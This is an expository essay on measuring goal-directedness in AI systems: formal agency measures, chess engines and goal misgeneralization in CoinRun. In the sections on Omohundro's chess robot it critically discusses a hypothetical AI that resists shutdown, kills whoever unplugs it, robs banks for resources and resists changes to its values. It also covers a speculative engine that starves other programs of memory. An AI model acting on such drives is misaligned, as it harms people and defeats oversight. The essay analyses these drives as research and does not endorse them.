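They tried this on a triangle in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could move in four directions, and the experimenter chose its path. Described as a device, the triangle responds to its last move and whatever is in front of it. This gives 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4^24, or about 280 trillion, possible rules. Described as an agent, the triangle heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes.

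The odds were more than 200 million to one that the triangle was a device when it ran in circles for 25 steps, and about 900 to one that it was an agent when it went straight to the magenta balloon. The odds also favored an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. The triangle had the same four moves available each time, so the number of moves can't explain the different results.

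Orseau and colleagues consider a thermostat a borderline case because the rule "if it's too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting".

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that the method fails when a system has few possible actions. If the mouse can only go left or right, "go right" is already about as short as a description of its behavior can be, so describing a goal instead can't shorten it.

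We can apply Orseau and colleagues' formulas to such a mouse, though they didn't do so themselves. Suppose the cheese is always on the right and the mouse goes right 20 times in a row. If we start with no idea how reliable the mouse is, this run has a probability of 1/21 under both kinds of description. The probability that the mouse is an agent therefore stays at one half, however long we watch.

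Suppose the cheese is on the left in ten of the runs and the mouse finds it every time. The agent description still gives 1/21, but the device description needs a separately learned response for each side and gives 1/11 × 1/11, or 1/121. The probability of an agent rises to 85 per cent, although the mouse still has only two moves. So the objection holds for a mouse in one unchanging situation, but varying the situation can be enough to answer it.

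Having more possible moves also raises the probability, but for a worse reason. Suppose the mouse has four possible moves, the cheese is always on the right, and the mouse turns right 20 times. The formulas then give 99 per cent. The device description initially treats every mixture of the four responses as equally likely, so a mouse that always turns right is less probable under it than it would be with two possible moves. But this mouse may simply have a habit of turning right, and the moves it never makes are no evidence against that.

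The 85 per cent also depends on which devices we consider. A device with one rule for both sides, such as "turn towards the stronger smell", would predict the mouse's behaviour exactly as well as the agent description. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability depends on such things, and call it subjective because it reflects the observer's background knowledge.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues also object that the method considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't have been bigger if the pipe had been wider. They therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

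In their example, there is ice on the grid. The mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Finding it is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, so the value of each move is just the probability of finding the cheese:

- **Right:** 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- **Left:** 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

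The mouse should go right. If the chance of slipping rises to 0.75, the two values swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese should set off left in order to slide right. It should also go left if the chance of slipping is unchanged but the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9. If both change, it should go right.

A change tests the mouse only if it is large enough to make the other move better. With a slip chance of 0.4, going right is still better, by 0.58 to 0.42, so a mouse that keeps going right hasn't failed the test. The mouse must also be able to find out about the change, for example by learning over repeated trials.

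Under this definition, the mouse needs at least two moves, because with only one it would have no other policy to adopt. The number of moves doesn't otherwise matter.

Changing the ice is a consequence test, since it alters where a move takes the mouse. Moving the cheese is harder to classify. Kenton and colleagues' model has only three variables (the mouse's choice, its position and its utility), so moving the cheese changes what each position is worth. It therefore looks like a value test, even though the cheese is as good as before. Adding a fourth variable, for whether the mouse gets the cheese, would separate the two kinds of test. Moving the cheese would then change which positions lead to it, while making it taste bad would change only what getting it is worth, as devaluation did for the rats' food.

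The value test is awkward with only two moves. If the mouse is too full to want cheese, both moves are equally good, but it still has to make one of them, whereas a rat can stop pressing the lever. To test the mouse, we would have to make the cheese worse than nothing and see whether the mouse avoided it. Letting the mouse stay put would make it easier to test, but it's hard to see how that would give it a goal it had lacked.

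Kenton and colleagues can also distinguish what the mouse wants from the means it uses to get it. If the mouse's position no longer affected its chance of getting cheese, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position matters to it only as a means.

The thermostat fails the consequence test, so by itself it isn't an agent on their definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat a trained network that has stopped learning the same way. This reasonably explains where a simple device gets its apparent purpose, but it doesn't help us compare devices. The makers of the household timer would also have designed it differently if ovens had worked differently, so the timer and its makers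 together would qualify too.

### What a choice between two actions can reveal

A choice between two actions can reveal a lot about what an agent believes about the world. Levine describes an agent choosing between two medical treatments, where a hidden factor determines which one works. We set the probability of this factor, tell the agent that probability, and gradually raise it until the agent switches treatments. At that point, the two treatments must look equally good to the agent, so we can infer how effective it believes they are.

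Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt turned this method into a theorem. If an agent's choices stay close to the best possible across a large enough range of changes to its surroundings, its behaviour determines an approximate causal model of the parts of the world that matter to its utility. The theorem covers only decisions that don't alter those parts of the world, so it wouldn't apply directly to the mouse on ice. It also doesn't show that the agent stores such a model.

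The method works only if we already know what the agent wants. Levine points out that the same behaviour can fit many combinations of goal and world-model. A mouse that goes right may want cheese and think it is on the right, or it may want to avoid cheese and think it is on the left. It may also want cheese, think it is on the left and expect to slip. To rule some of these out, we would need to know what the mouse has seen or have independent evidence that it likes cheese. Giving it more moves wouldn't be enough, because a mouse that ran from cheese in a large maze might still want the cheese but be wrong about where it was.

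### How well does a goal predict its moves?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. They object that Kenton and colleagues' method requires someone to label certain variables as mechanisms, and that the same mouse counts as an agent with those labels but not without them. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, depends on how well we can predict the mouse's moves by assuming it is trying to achieve something.

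To make a prediction, they choose a utility function U and use the most random policy that would do equally well by it, so that they assume as little as possible. For a single decision, that policy takes action a in situation s with probability

P_β(a | s) = exp(β·E[U | a, s]) / Σ exp(β·E[U | a′, s]).

E[U | a, s] is the utility to expect from the action, and the sum covers every available action a′. The number β sets how reliably the policy picks better actions. It picks at random if β is 0, always picks the best action as β grows without limit, and prefers worse actions if β is negative. For a choice among n actions, the score of the mouse's actual policy π is

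MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[log P_β(a | s) − log(1/n)].

The score is how much better the best such prediction does than a uniformly random guess, averaged over what the mouse actually does. If the mouse makes several decisions, the score sums the differences before taking the maximum.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, there is no ice, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse can tell which side it is on. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, using natural logarithms. For a random guess, the average is log(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. If it always went to the cheese, it would score 0.69, or log 2.

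MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score lies between 0 and the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of actions available. A policy that picks at random scores 0. A policy reaches the upper limit if it is the only best one or the only worst one. Because β can be negative, a mouse that always runs from the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it.

### More moves and more names for them

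The upper limit rises with the number of actions, which makes it look as if the measure favours systems that can do more. MacDermott and colleagues don't work out what happens when the mouse gets extra moves, but their formula gives these results:

| What the mouse can choose from | Chance of success at random | Score if right 80% of the time | Score if always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moves, one right | 50% | 0.19 | 0.69 |
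| Four moves, one right and three equally bad | 25% | 0.67 | 1.39 |
| Ten names for each of the two original moves | 50% | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Ten names for the right move, one for the wrong one | 91% | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| One name for the right move, ten for the wrong one | 9% | 1.44 | 2.40 |

With four moves, the mouse has more ways to go wrong, so being right 80 per cent of the time is more impressive. Giving each of the original two moves ten names leaves the score at 0.19. It raises the theoretical limit to log 20, or about 3.00, but no mouse can reach that limit because ten choices are now equally good.

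The last two rows show that this works only if each move has the same number of names. When the right move has ten names and the wrong one has one, choosing a name at random leads to the cheese 91 per cent of the time. A mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time does worse than chance, so it appears to be slightly avoiding it.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes the same problem in policies of the form P_β. Suppose a language model chooses among 11 equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Such a policy gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91 per cent and the other reply about 9 per cent. One remedy is to group similar actions before applying the formula. For the mouse, this would mean grouping the names of actions that have the same effect.

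Where every action simply succeeds or fails, the whole calculation reduces to

score = s·log(s/c) + (1 − s)·log((1 − s)/(1 − c)),

where s is how often the mouse succeeds and c is how often it would succeed at random. The number of moves doesn't appear in this formula, and neither does the number of outcomes. Three different wrong turnings give the same result as three names for one wrong turning. Greater breadth raises the score only if it makes success by luck less likely.

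### Goals that a system can't affect

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any utility its decisions can't influence. If nothing the mouse does affects the utility, all its policies do equally well. The most random policy chooses uniformly, so the best prediction is no better than a random guess, and the score is zero.

This resembles the modest scope view. If a chess program has no influence over whether its opponent goes home happy, it scores zero for having that goal, however well it plays. But the program's moves probably do affect its opponent's mood, even though it can't represent that mood, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out such a goal.

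*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* challenges the measure with odd cases. In one, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Because the second mouse's moves change its path but not the result, it is unclear whether the mouse "affects" its utility. But the proof requires only that every policy does equally well, so this mouse also scores zero.

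The grid without cheese is a more serious problem. A mouse might search it because it wants cheese and doesn't know there is none. Experimenters rely on something similar when they test rats after devaluing their food. The lever delivers nothing during the test, so pressing has no influence on food, and the score for wanting food would be zero. Yet this is when the rats' pressing is the best evidence of whether they want it. To get a sensible score, we would have to calculate it for the world the rat has learned to expect, where pressing still brings food. So the theorem is convincing as a limit on what behaviour can show in a given environment, but it is too strict as a limit on what an animal can want.

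### More of a goal, or more evidence for one?

If we watch the two-move mouse for ten separate trials and treat them as one long problem, its score is about 1.93 instead of 0.19. The score rises because we have seen more of the same behaviour, which makes luck a less likely explanation for the mouse's success, not because the mouse wants cheese more. MacDermott and colleagues accept this interpretation, and they warn that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

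Their experiment also supports this. They used a grid with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it, and scored the best possible policies. The score was 37.8 with one goal square and 21.4 with two. The agent had the same moves and pursued its goal as well as possible in both cases, but a target of two squares was easier to hit, so success was weaker evidence of the goal. When they instead searched for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, the score fell only from 34.3 to 32.1. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour was still good evidence of a narrower goal.

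*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a measure that comes closer to capturing how fully a system pursues a goal. It compares the system's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities, on a scale from 0 for random performance to 1 for full use. If our mouse's sense of smell is right only 80 per cent of the time, finding the cheese 80 per cent of the time would earn it a 1, whether it had two moves or four. If it could smell the cheese perfectly, the same result would suggest that it wasn't trying as hard as it could. The measure is difficult to apply because somebody has to test the mouse's abilities separately, in tasks where it is making an effort.

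These results also depend on what we choose to measure. A mouse that always goes left gets the maximum score for the goal of going left, but zero for the goal of getting cheese that is equally often on either side. The household timer scores well if we suppose that it wants the oven on at six and the lawn watered at seven, because it does exactly that. It would score worse for the goal of watering the lawn only when it is dry, since it also waters the lawn in the rain. Kenton and colleagues admit that which variables count as decisions or utilities depends on which ones we include in the model. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. This is less worrying if we choose a frame for a reason, such as wanting to know whether the timer responds to the state of the lawn.

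A high score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure still doesn't establish flexibility. The two noughts-and-crosses programs in Shah's essay play identically under the normal rules, so they would get the same score for trying to win, although only one can adjust when the rules change. A mouse that follows a lamp would score as well as one that follows cheese if the lamp was always next to the cheese. We would have to move the lamp to tell the two mice apart. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that their measure may not carry over to new conditions, and suggest combining it with changes to the environment like those Kenton and colleagues use.

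Even Kenton and colleagues' definition doesn't require the mouse to find a new means of reaching the cheese. In the row of three squares, it couldn't find one. If we put a wall between the mouse and the cheese on its right, going left leads to a dead end. But if we add more squares and bend the row into a ring, the mouse can go the long way round when the short way is blocked. It still has only two moves, and we gave it the second route by changing the corridor rather than the mouse.

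## Chess engines

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. It usually has about thirty legal moves to choose from, compared with the mouse's two, but it can only rearrange pieces on a board. It is a clear example of a flexible system with a narrow range of actions, and people who disagree about whether machines have goals often discuss it.

### How an engine chooses a move

If each side has thirty legal moves, there are 900 ways to play one move and one reply, and 810,000 ways to play two moves and two replies. An engine can't follow every line to the end of the game, so it searches a limited number of moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches.

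Suppose it can play move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The resulting positions have these scores, with higher numbers better for the engine:

- **After A:** +3 or +2
- **After B:** +1 or −1

The engine scores each move as if the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the engine. A is therefore worth +2 and B is worth −1, so the engine plays A. Alpha-beta pruning reduces the computation needed. Once the engine has calculated that A is worth +2, it can reject B after finding one reply that scores +1, without examining the other reply.

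*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes Stockfish, the engine that won the main computer chess championship in 2016. Stockfish scored a position by adding up features written by people, such as the value of the pieces, their mobility and the safety of the king, each with its own weight. The total is misleading in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so the engine played out any captures and checks before scoring. It examined about 70 million positions a second.

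Their own program, AlphaZero, replaces the hand-written features with a neural network. The network takes a position s and returns two things:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p assigns a probability to each possible move, v estimates the result of the game, and θ stands for all the numbers that training adjusts. A win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so v should be 0.4 in a position that leads to a win 60 per cent of the time, a draw 20 per cent and a loss 20 per cent.

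AlphaZero uses the network to guide its search. It plays out many lines from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that the search hasn't tried often. At the end of each line, the network scores the new position, and the program includes this score in the averages for the moves that led there. When the search ends, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often. The search is so selective that AlphaZero needs to examine only about 80,000 positions a second.

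It began by playing randomly against itself, and training adjusted θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises the network when its estimate v differs from the actual result, z. The second penalises it when its move probabilities differ from π, which records how often the search tried each move. The last penalises large values in θ, and c sets how strongly. The network thus learns to predict immediately what the search takes longer to find. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, and in a later match of 100 games it won 28 and drew the rest.

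*Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of chess positions at about 10^47. AlphaZero has 4,672 labels for moves, most of which represent illegal moves in any given position. But its training distinguishes only three final outcomes (win, draw and loss), and none of them involves anything outside chess.

### Three tests inside the game

We can apply the value test to the simple engine by reversing its scoring. The positions after A now score −3 or −2, and those after B score −1 or +1. A is worth −3 and B is worth −1, so the engine plays B. We changed the scores but not the search, whereas the thermostat had no separate scores to change.

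Experimenters injected rats with lithium chloride to see whether changing the animals would change their pressing. Reversing the engine's scores is a similar change, so the objection that it simply creates a different engine is weak. A better reason for caution is that reversed scores may not produce good play. An engine trying to get checkmated by an unwilling opponent probably needs plenty of pieces to force the checkmate, but the reversed scores favor throwing them away.

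AlphaZero has a similar problem. If we reversed only the scores for finished games, its network would keep rating unfinished positions by the old standard. The program might build an overwhelming position and then avoid giving mate. It would need more training to play the new game well.

To run the consequence test, we can let bishops jump like knights and add this rule to the engine's model of the game. The search will then generate the new moves and the positions that follow from them. AlphaZero wouldn't need new labels, because each label gives a starting square and a type of movement without naming the piece. Its network would probably assign the new moves low probabilities at first, so the search might be slow to examine them.

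The engine passes the test only because we gave it the new rule. If bishops began to jump like knights on the real board and nobody updated the program, it would keep planning with the old rule. The rats had to find out for themselves that food now came without pressing. An engine that plans from fixed rules can't discover such a change, although one that kept learning from its games might.

The new-means test is the easiest of the three. When the opponent blocks a winning line, the engine searches again from the new position and finds another win if one is within reach. Chess has 10^47 possible positions, so most middlegame positions the engine encounters are new to it.

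However, the Stockfish that Silver and colleagues describe searches for only part of the game. It takes its first moves from a prepared book of openings. When only six or sometimes seven pieces remain, it looks up the best move in a precalculated table. If bishops began to jump like knights, the table would be wrong, and changing the rules used in the search would not correct it. The program is therefore flexible in the middle of a game but more like the table-based noughts-and-crosses program near the end.

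When chess engines were much weaker, Dennett observed in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that even a chess computer's designers often couldn't predict its moves from its program. He thought an opponent's best hope was to ask what move would be most rational given the machine's goals, constraints and information. The goals include checkmate and winning pieces, and the constraints are the rules and the starting position. The value test changes the goals, and the consequence test changes the constraints.

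A weak player can't use Dennett's method to predict a strong engine's next move, because finding the best move requires playing as well as the engine does. But the weak player can confidently predict who will win. This is William James's contrast again, between a predictable end and an unpredictable path. Dennett also called the machine's rationality "pinched and artificial", because no person or animal exists only to play chess. He didn't think this made predicting the machine by its goals any less useful.

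### Playing without search

Some chess programs don't search ahead through possible moves. They run a network once on the current position and play the move it rates highest. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes one such program, BT4, which plays at grandmaster level and won all five games against a strong human player. So good play alone doesn't show that a program is searching.

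Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar but weaker network on about 528 million positions, each labelled with the move that Stockfish thought best. They then tested it in a tournament against five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish:

| Game | What is different | The network's place out of six |
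|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | Nothing | 3rd |
| Chess960 | The pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order | 5th |
| Horde | White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black must capture everything | 6th |

The network can find some good moves in kinds of position that were absent from its training, so it did more than repeat memorised games and partly passes the new-means test. It completely solved 55 per cent of puzzles with combinations of pieces that its training had excluded, compared with 59 per cent of ordinary puzzles. In Chess960, it made legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time, but its drop to fifth place there suggests that it relied on familiar positions more than the searching engines did.

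Against people on the website Lichess, however, its rating was about the same in Chess960 as in standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest this is because human players also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so shuffling the pieces handicaps both sides.

Horde looks like a value test, because Black can't win by checkmate and has to capture all of White's pieces instead. The network won 76 of its 250 games as Black, but this doesn't show that it had adopted the new aim. Capturing pieces is usually a good idea in standard chess too, so it could have won these games by playing as it always did. Its only input is the current position, which doesn't indicate that the aim has changed.

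Standard Stockfish can't play Horde, because the engine's aim is checkmate and White has no king. Mészáros and colleagues had to use Fairy-Stockfish, a version with the rules of many chess variants built in. The same kind of search can pursue a new aim once someone supplies it, and even the weakest version of Fairy-Stockfish did better than the network. Giving the network a new aim would require training it again.

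*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that propose a move instantly as planning implicitly, whereas programs that search plan explicitly. That may be right, since a network could look ahead to some extent within a single run. But if the aim and the rules are mixed into millions of trained numbers, an experimenter can't change one without disturbing the rest. So without its search, AlphaZero could still play good moves but would be much less able to pass the value and consequence tests.

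### Omohundro's chess robot

An engine that passes all three tests inside the game might still have no goals outside it. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that even a goal as harmless as playing chess could lead a machine to do things that have nothing to do with the board. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, he predicts that a chess robot would try to stop people from switching it off, because it can't play chess while it is off.

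*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the fullest version of the example. The robot's utility function rewards it for winning as many games as possible against good players. It can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent that, and nothing in its utility function counts against killing the person unplugging it. More computing power and money for chess books and tutors would help it play, so it also has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would resist an attempt to make it value draughts, because it would then play less chess.

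For this to work, the robot's utility must depend on games it will play in the future. The robot must also be able to predict that someone pulling the plug would prevent those games, and be able to act to stop that. Omohundro includes the ability to act in his definition of an intelligent system, which pursues its goal "by taking actions in the world", and he assumes that the system can model the effects of its actions.

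AlphaZero meets none of these conditions. Its score covers only the current game. Its search doesn't represent being switched off, because every branch consists of legal moves, and none of those moves could keep it on. It can pursue checkmate very flexibly without having any reason to stay switched on.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says that the basic AI drives apply to any system trying to accomplish something, including bacteria and committees. This claim is too broad if a chess engine that searches for moves counts as trying to win. The argument is more convincing for the robot he describes, whose goal and knowledge already extend beyond the chessboard.

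### What Broersen's objection shows

Jan Broersen replied to Omohundro in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems. He first denies that existing programs have goals. Whether a program uses hand-written rules or a neural network, he thinks the goal of winning belongs to people, because they define the game and write the procedure that searches it.

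His main argument doesn't depend on this. He says that even if we describe a chess program as having a goal, the goal has meaning only within the search space that people gave the program, which for chess is the set of possible games. More computing power would never take it outside that space, because a strategy that involves the outside world is not a strategy in chess. He concludes that the program cannot, by definition, do what Omohundro fears.

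The engine could have a goal even though people chose its aim. Evolution gave rats their taste for food, and the rats still acted on it. Broersen denies that the program has any goals, and adds that no existing technique produces programs that have goals in exactly the way we do. But a program without goals like ours could still have a simpler kind, and Broersen sets the point aside before making his main argument.

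The argument is stronger as a claim about what the engine's goal concerns. The engine scores only positions, so it can't rank one situation above another if the position is the same in both. This claim, the modest scope view, seems correct for an ordinary engine.

It might also be a claim about what the engine can do. More computing power lets the engine search further ahead but doesn't give it new kinds of move. That is correct too, but being unable to act is different from having no goal. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but can't act on the world. Such a person can still want things.

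Giving a chess engine more possible actions need not change its goal. Suppose we connect an ordinary engine to a robot arm strong enough to throw its opponent across the room. If the search still considers only legal moves and scores only positions, the engine will use the arm only to move pieces.

Suppose we leave the engine with its usual moves but score it on how many games it wins in a year. We also give it a model that predicts whether an opponent who has just lost will play again. If people who lose badly tend to leave, the engine might start to win narrowly. It would then be choosing its moves partly for their effect on whether people come back, so its goal would extend beyond the board even though it could still only move pieces.

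Broersen anticipates examples that widen the search space, and says they beg the question. If we taught chess to a military drone that could identify and kill people, he writes, we shouldn't be surprised when it killed its opponent. This is a fair reply to the fear that today's engines will break out of their games. But a search space includes both the situations a program can represent and the actions it can evaluate, and the second engine only needed to represent more situations. The drone might not kill its opponent, either. If its chess program evaluates only chess moves, its weapons are no more relevant to winning than the engine's robot arm was. The program would also have to evaluate firing as a way to win.

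So the argument supports two separate claims, that an ordinary engine's goals are limited and that its possible actions are limited. It doesn't show that the engine has no goals, or that a system with few possible actions must have an equally narrow goal.

### Can AlphaZero come to want more?

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2020) agree with Broersen about existing programs but give a different reason. They define a desire for p as a disposition to take whatever actions the agent believes are likely to bring about p. They call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because it produces a desire to eat salad when the rabbit believes there is salad nearby, and it would produce other desires if the rabbit had other beliefs.

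Jebari and Lundborg hold that AlphaZero wants to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position, not to win chess matches. If it wanted to win matches and knew enough about the world, they argue, it would try to persuade people to play against it. They still call it an agent, and even a superintelligent one with respect to its own goal, because no human is as good at achieving that goal. They describe a thermostat as a very specialised agent and a dog as a general one. Breadth therefore affects how general an agent is, but they don't treat it as a condition for being one.

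They then argue that AlphaZero could never acquire wider desires by itself:

1. An agent can gain new beliefs by learning about the world, but it can get a new desire only from desires it already has or from some outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
2. A desire can produce only desires that serve it. The desire for a winning position can produce a desire to advance a particular pawn, but not a desire to make paper clips.
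3. So an agent whose desires all concern one domain will never develop desires that direct it in others, however intelligent it becomes.

The second step is open to question. By Jebari and Lundborg's own definition, an agent that desires a winning position will do whatever it believes will bring one about. If AlphaZero came to believe that a loud noise would make its opponent blunder, and it could make one, its existing desire would lead it to do so. The desire stays unproductive because AlphaZero can't form such beliefs or act on them. Jebari and Lundborg could answer that the desire is for a position reached by the rules of chess. Those rules might exclude making a noise, but they wouldn't exclude getting a faster computer between games.

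Jebari and Lundborg consider a similar objection about machines that act in the real world. An automatic lawnmower might learn that sticks get in its way and come to want to remove the tree that drops them. They reply that we tend to credit such machines with broader desires than they have. A robot vacuum cleaner's instructions are more like "turn at a random angle after hitting something" than a desire for a clean room. That is a good answer for the vacuum cleaner, but it doesn't apply to a machine that chooses its actions by whether they will leave the room clean.

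The argument is strongest against the idea that AlphaZero would become Omohundro's robot just by getting better at chess. Searching a chess tree more deeply gives AlphaZero no information about opponents, electricity or banks. Jebari and Lundborg accept that people could build a machine with productive desires, and they don't try to rule out someone doing so by mistake.

### Preferring to win

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree: goal-directedness, intelligence and "affordances", the range of things a system can do. On their account, a chess-playing AI is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and how much it can do is a separate matter. They think an AI must have all three parts to pose the dangers they worry about, so limiting a program to chess moves can make it safer without removing its goal.

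They explain preference as a choice that could have gone the other way. The rules of chess allow a program to aim at losing as easily as at winning, so its designers have to pick one. A program that learns only to estimate how likely each answer is involves no such choice, because the evidence determines what its estimates should be. But they also say that a program that sorts things into classes has a preference if its training artificially gives one class twice as much weight, and such a program could be completely inflexible. Preferring one outcome may be necessary for having a goal, but the flexibility view also requires flexible choice of means, which a searching engine has.

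One AI safety researcher draws a further distinction, between what people designed a system to do well and what the system itself wants. The network that Mészáros and colleagues trained makes this vivid. Its training rewarded it for matching Stockfish's moves, not for winning, yet from the outside it looks like a program that is trying to win. The same researcher grades six traits separately. A searching engine and Omohundro's robot would compare roughly like this:

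| Trait | Searching engine | Omohundro's robot |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness: knows that it is part of the world and affects it | No | Yes, it knows that it can't play when it is off |
| Planning: considers many possible plans, including long ones | Yes, but only sequences of chess moves | Yes, with any action it can take |
| Consequentialism: chooses plans by the value of their outcomes | Yes | Yes |
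| Scale: takes account of distant effects | Only to the end of the game | Yes, for all its future games |
| Coherence: works as a whole towards one plan | Yes | Yes |
| Flexibility: adapts its plans as circumstances change | Yes, within the game | Yes, in and out of the game |

The two machines differ mainly in self-awareness and scale. These traits depend on what a system represents and what it values, so adding possible moves would not produce either. A language model that plays chess on a computer it can also control is different, because it may know about the computer as well as the board.

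### Could a tree search affect other programs?

Chess engines have been far better than people for years. In an online discussion of Omohundro's argument, one participant pointed out that nobody had seen an engine shut down other programs on its computer to get more processing power. This is hard to reconcile with a theory that predicts such behaviour from any goal-directed system. Another participant said that a tree search would never find that strategy.

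A third participant replied that the engine might do so without having the idea. A search tree uses memory, and when a computer runs out, its operating system may shut down another program to free some. A network that controls how the tree grows might search so widely early in the game that it uses up the memory. If the operating system then shuts down other programs, the engine has more room to search and wins more often. Training would reinforce the wide early search, although the network would have no information about other programs. The participant admitted that AlphaZero might not learn this, and that it was more likely in a variant whose network controls the search more directly.

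This scenario is hypothetical and depends on details of the operating system. As the first participant answered, limiting the engine's memory would prevent it. But it shows that Broersen can't rule out every effect on the outside world by definition, because a chess program runs on a real computer, and training can reinforce side effects that aren't part of the game.

This doesn't mean the engine would have a goal concerning other programs. The new-means test helps here. If we limited the engine's memory, an engine with the goal of getting rid of the other programs would look for another way to do it, while the engine in the story would go back to searching in whatever way now won the most games.

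## Game-playing networks in changed levels

Training can reinforce a side effect that a chess engine has no goal of producing. It can also make it hard to tell what goal a network has, if it has one. In reinforcement learning, programmers let a network act in a simulated world, usually with a handful of possible actions, and give it points for certain results. They then adjust the network's numbers to make it more likely to repeat whatever led to points. Nobody writes a goal into the network, and once trained, it can play without receiving any points.

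Suppose a game has a coin at the right-hand end of every level, and touching the coin is the only way to score. A network that heads for coins will score the same as one that heads right, however many levels they play, so the programmers can't tell from a perfect training record which of the two they have made.

### The coin that moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this experiment with CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained a network for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin against the wall at the right-hand end. Then they tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The network still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to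 the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the network kept its skills in the new levels but used them to pursue something other than what had earned it points.

A player that runs right will touch some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels, and their network got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A program that switched at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50 per cent. They think the network may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, the network kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. But Langosco and colleagues found that their network missed the coin less often than a player that couldn't see the coin would have, so the coin may have attracted the network slightly.

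The coin had always been next to the end wall, so the network might have been heading for the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The network reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, which showed that it had learned to go right.

A second part of the network, the critic, learns to estimate how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Anyone who looked inside the network for its goal and found the critic would have expected the network to stop at the wall. Okasha suggested looking for a state that represents the goal and also helps to cause the behaviour. The critic fails the second condition, because it guides training but doesn't choose the moves.

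The network's possible actions don't explain why it ignored the coin. It had the moves to reach the coin, and other networks with the same moves learned to go for it. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels, networks were much more likely to pursue it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a network trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level could then collect them anywhere.

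It is less clear that going right is a goal at all. Going right has no end point, and a crude program that kept moving right got nearly as many coins. A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues gives better evidence of a goal. They trained a network to find cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner. When they moved the cheese, the network still went to the corner. Each maze was different, so a fixed series of moves would not have got it there.

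### How many levels must tell two goals apart?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that the problem can persist even if some training levels separate the two goals. Suppose each level has a score between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the levels separate the goals. A network that perfectly pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 point on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If one level in a hundred separates the goals, for example, the average falls by at most 0.01. If training stops within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, the network may still have the wrong goal.

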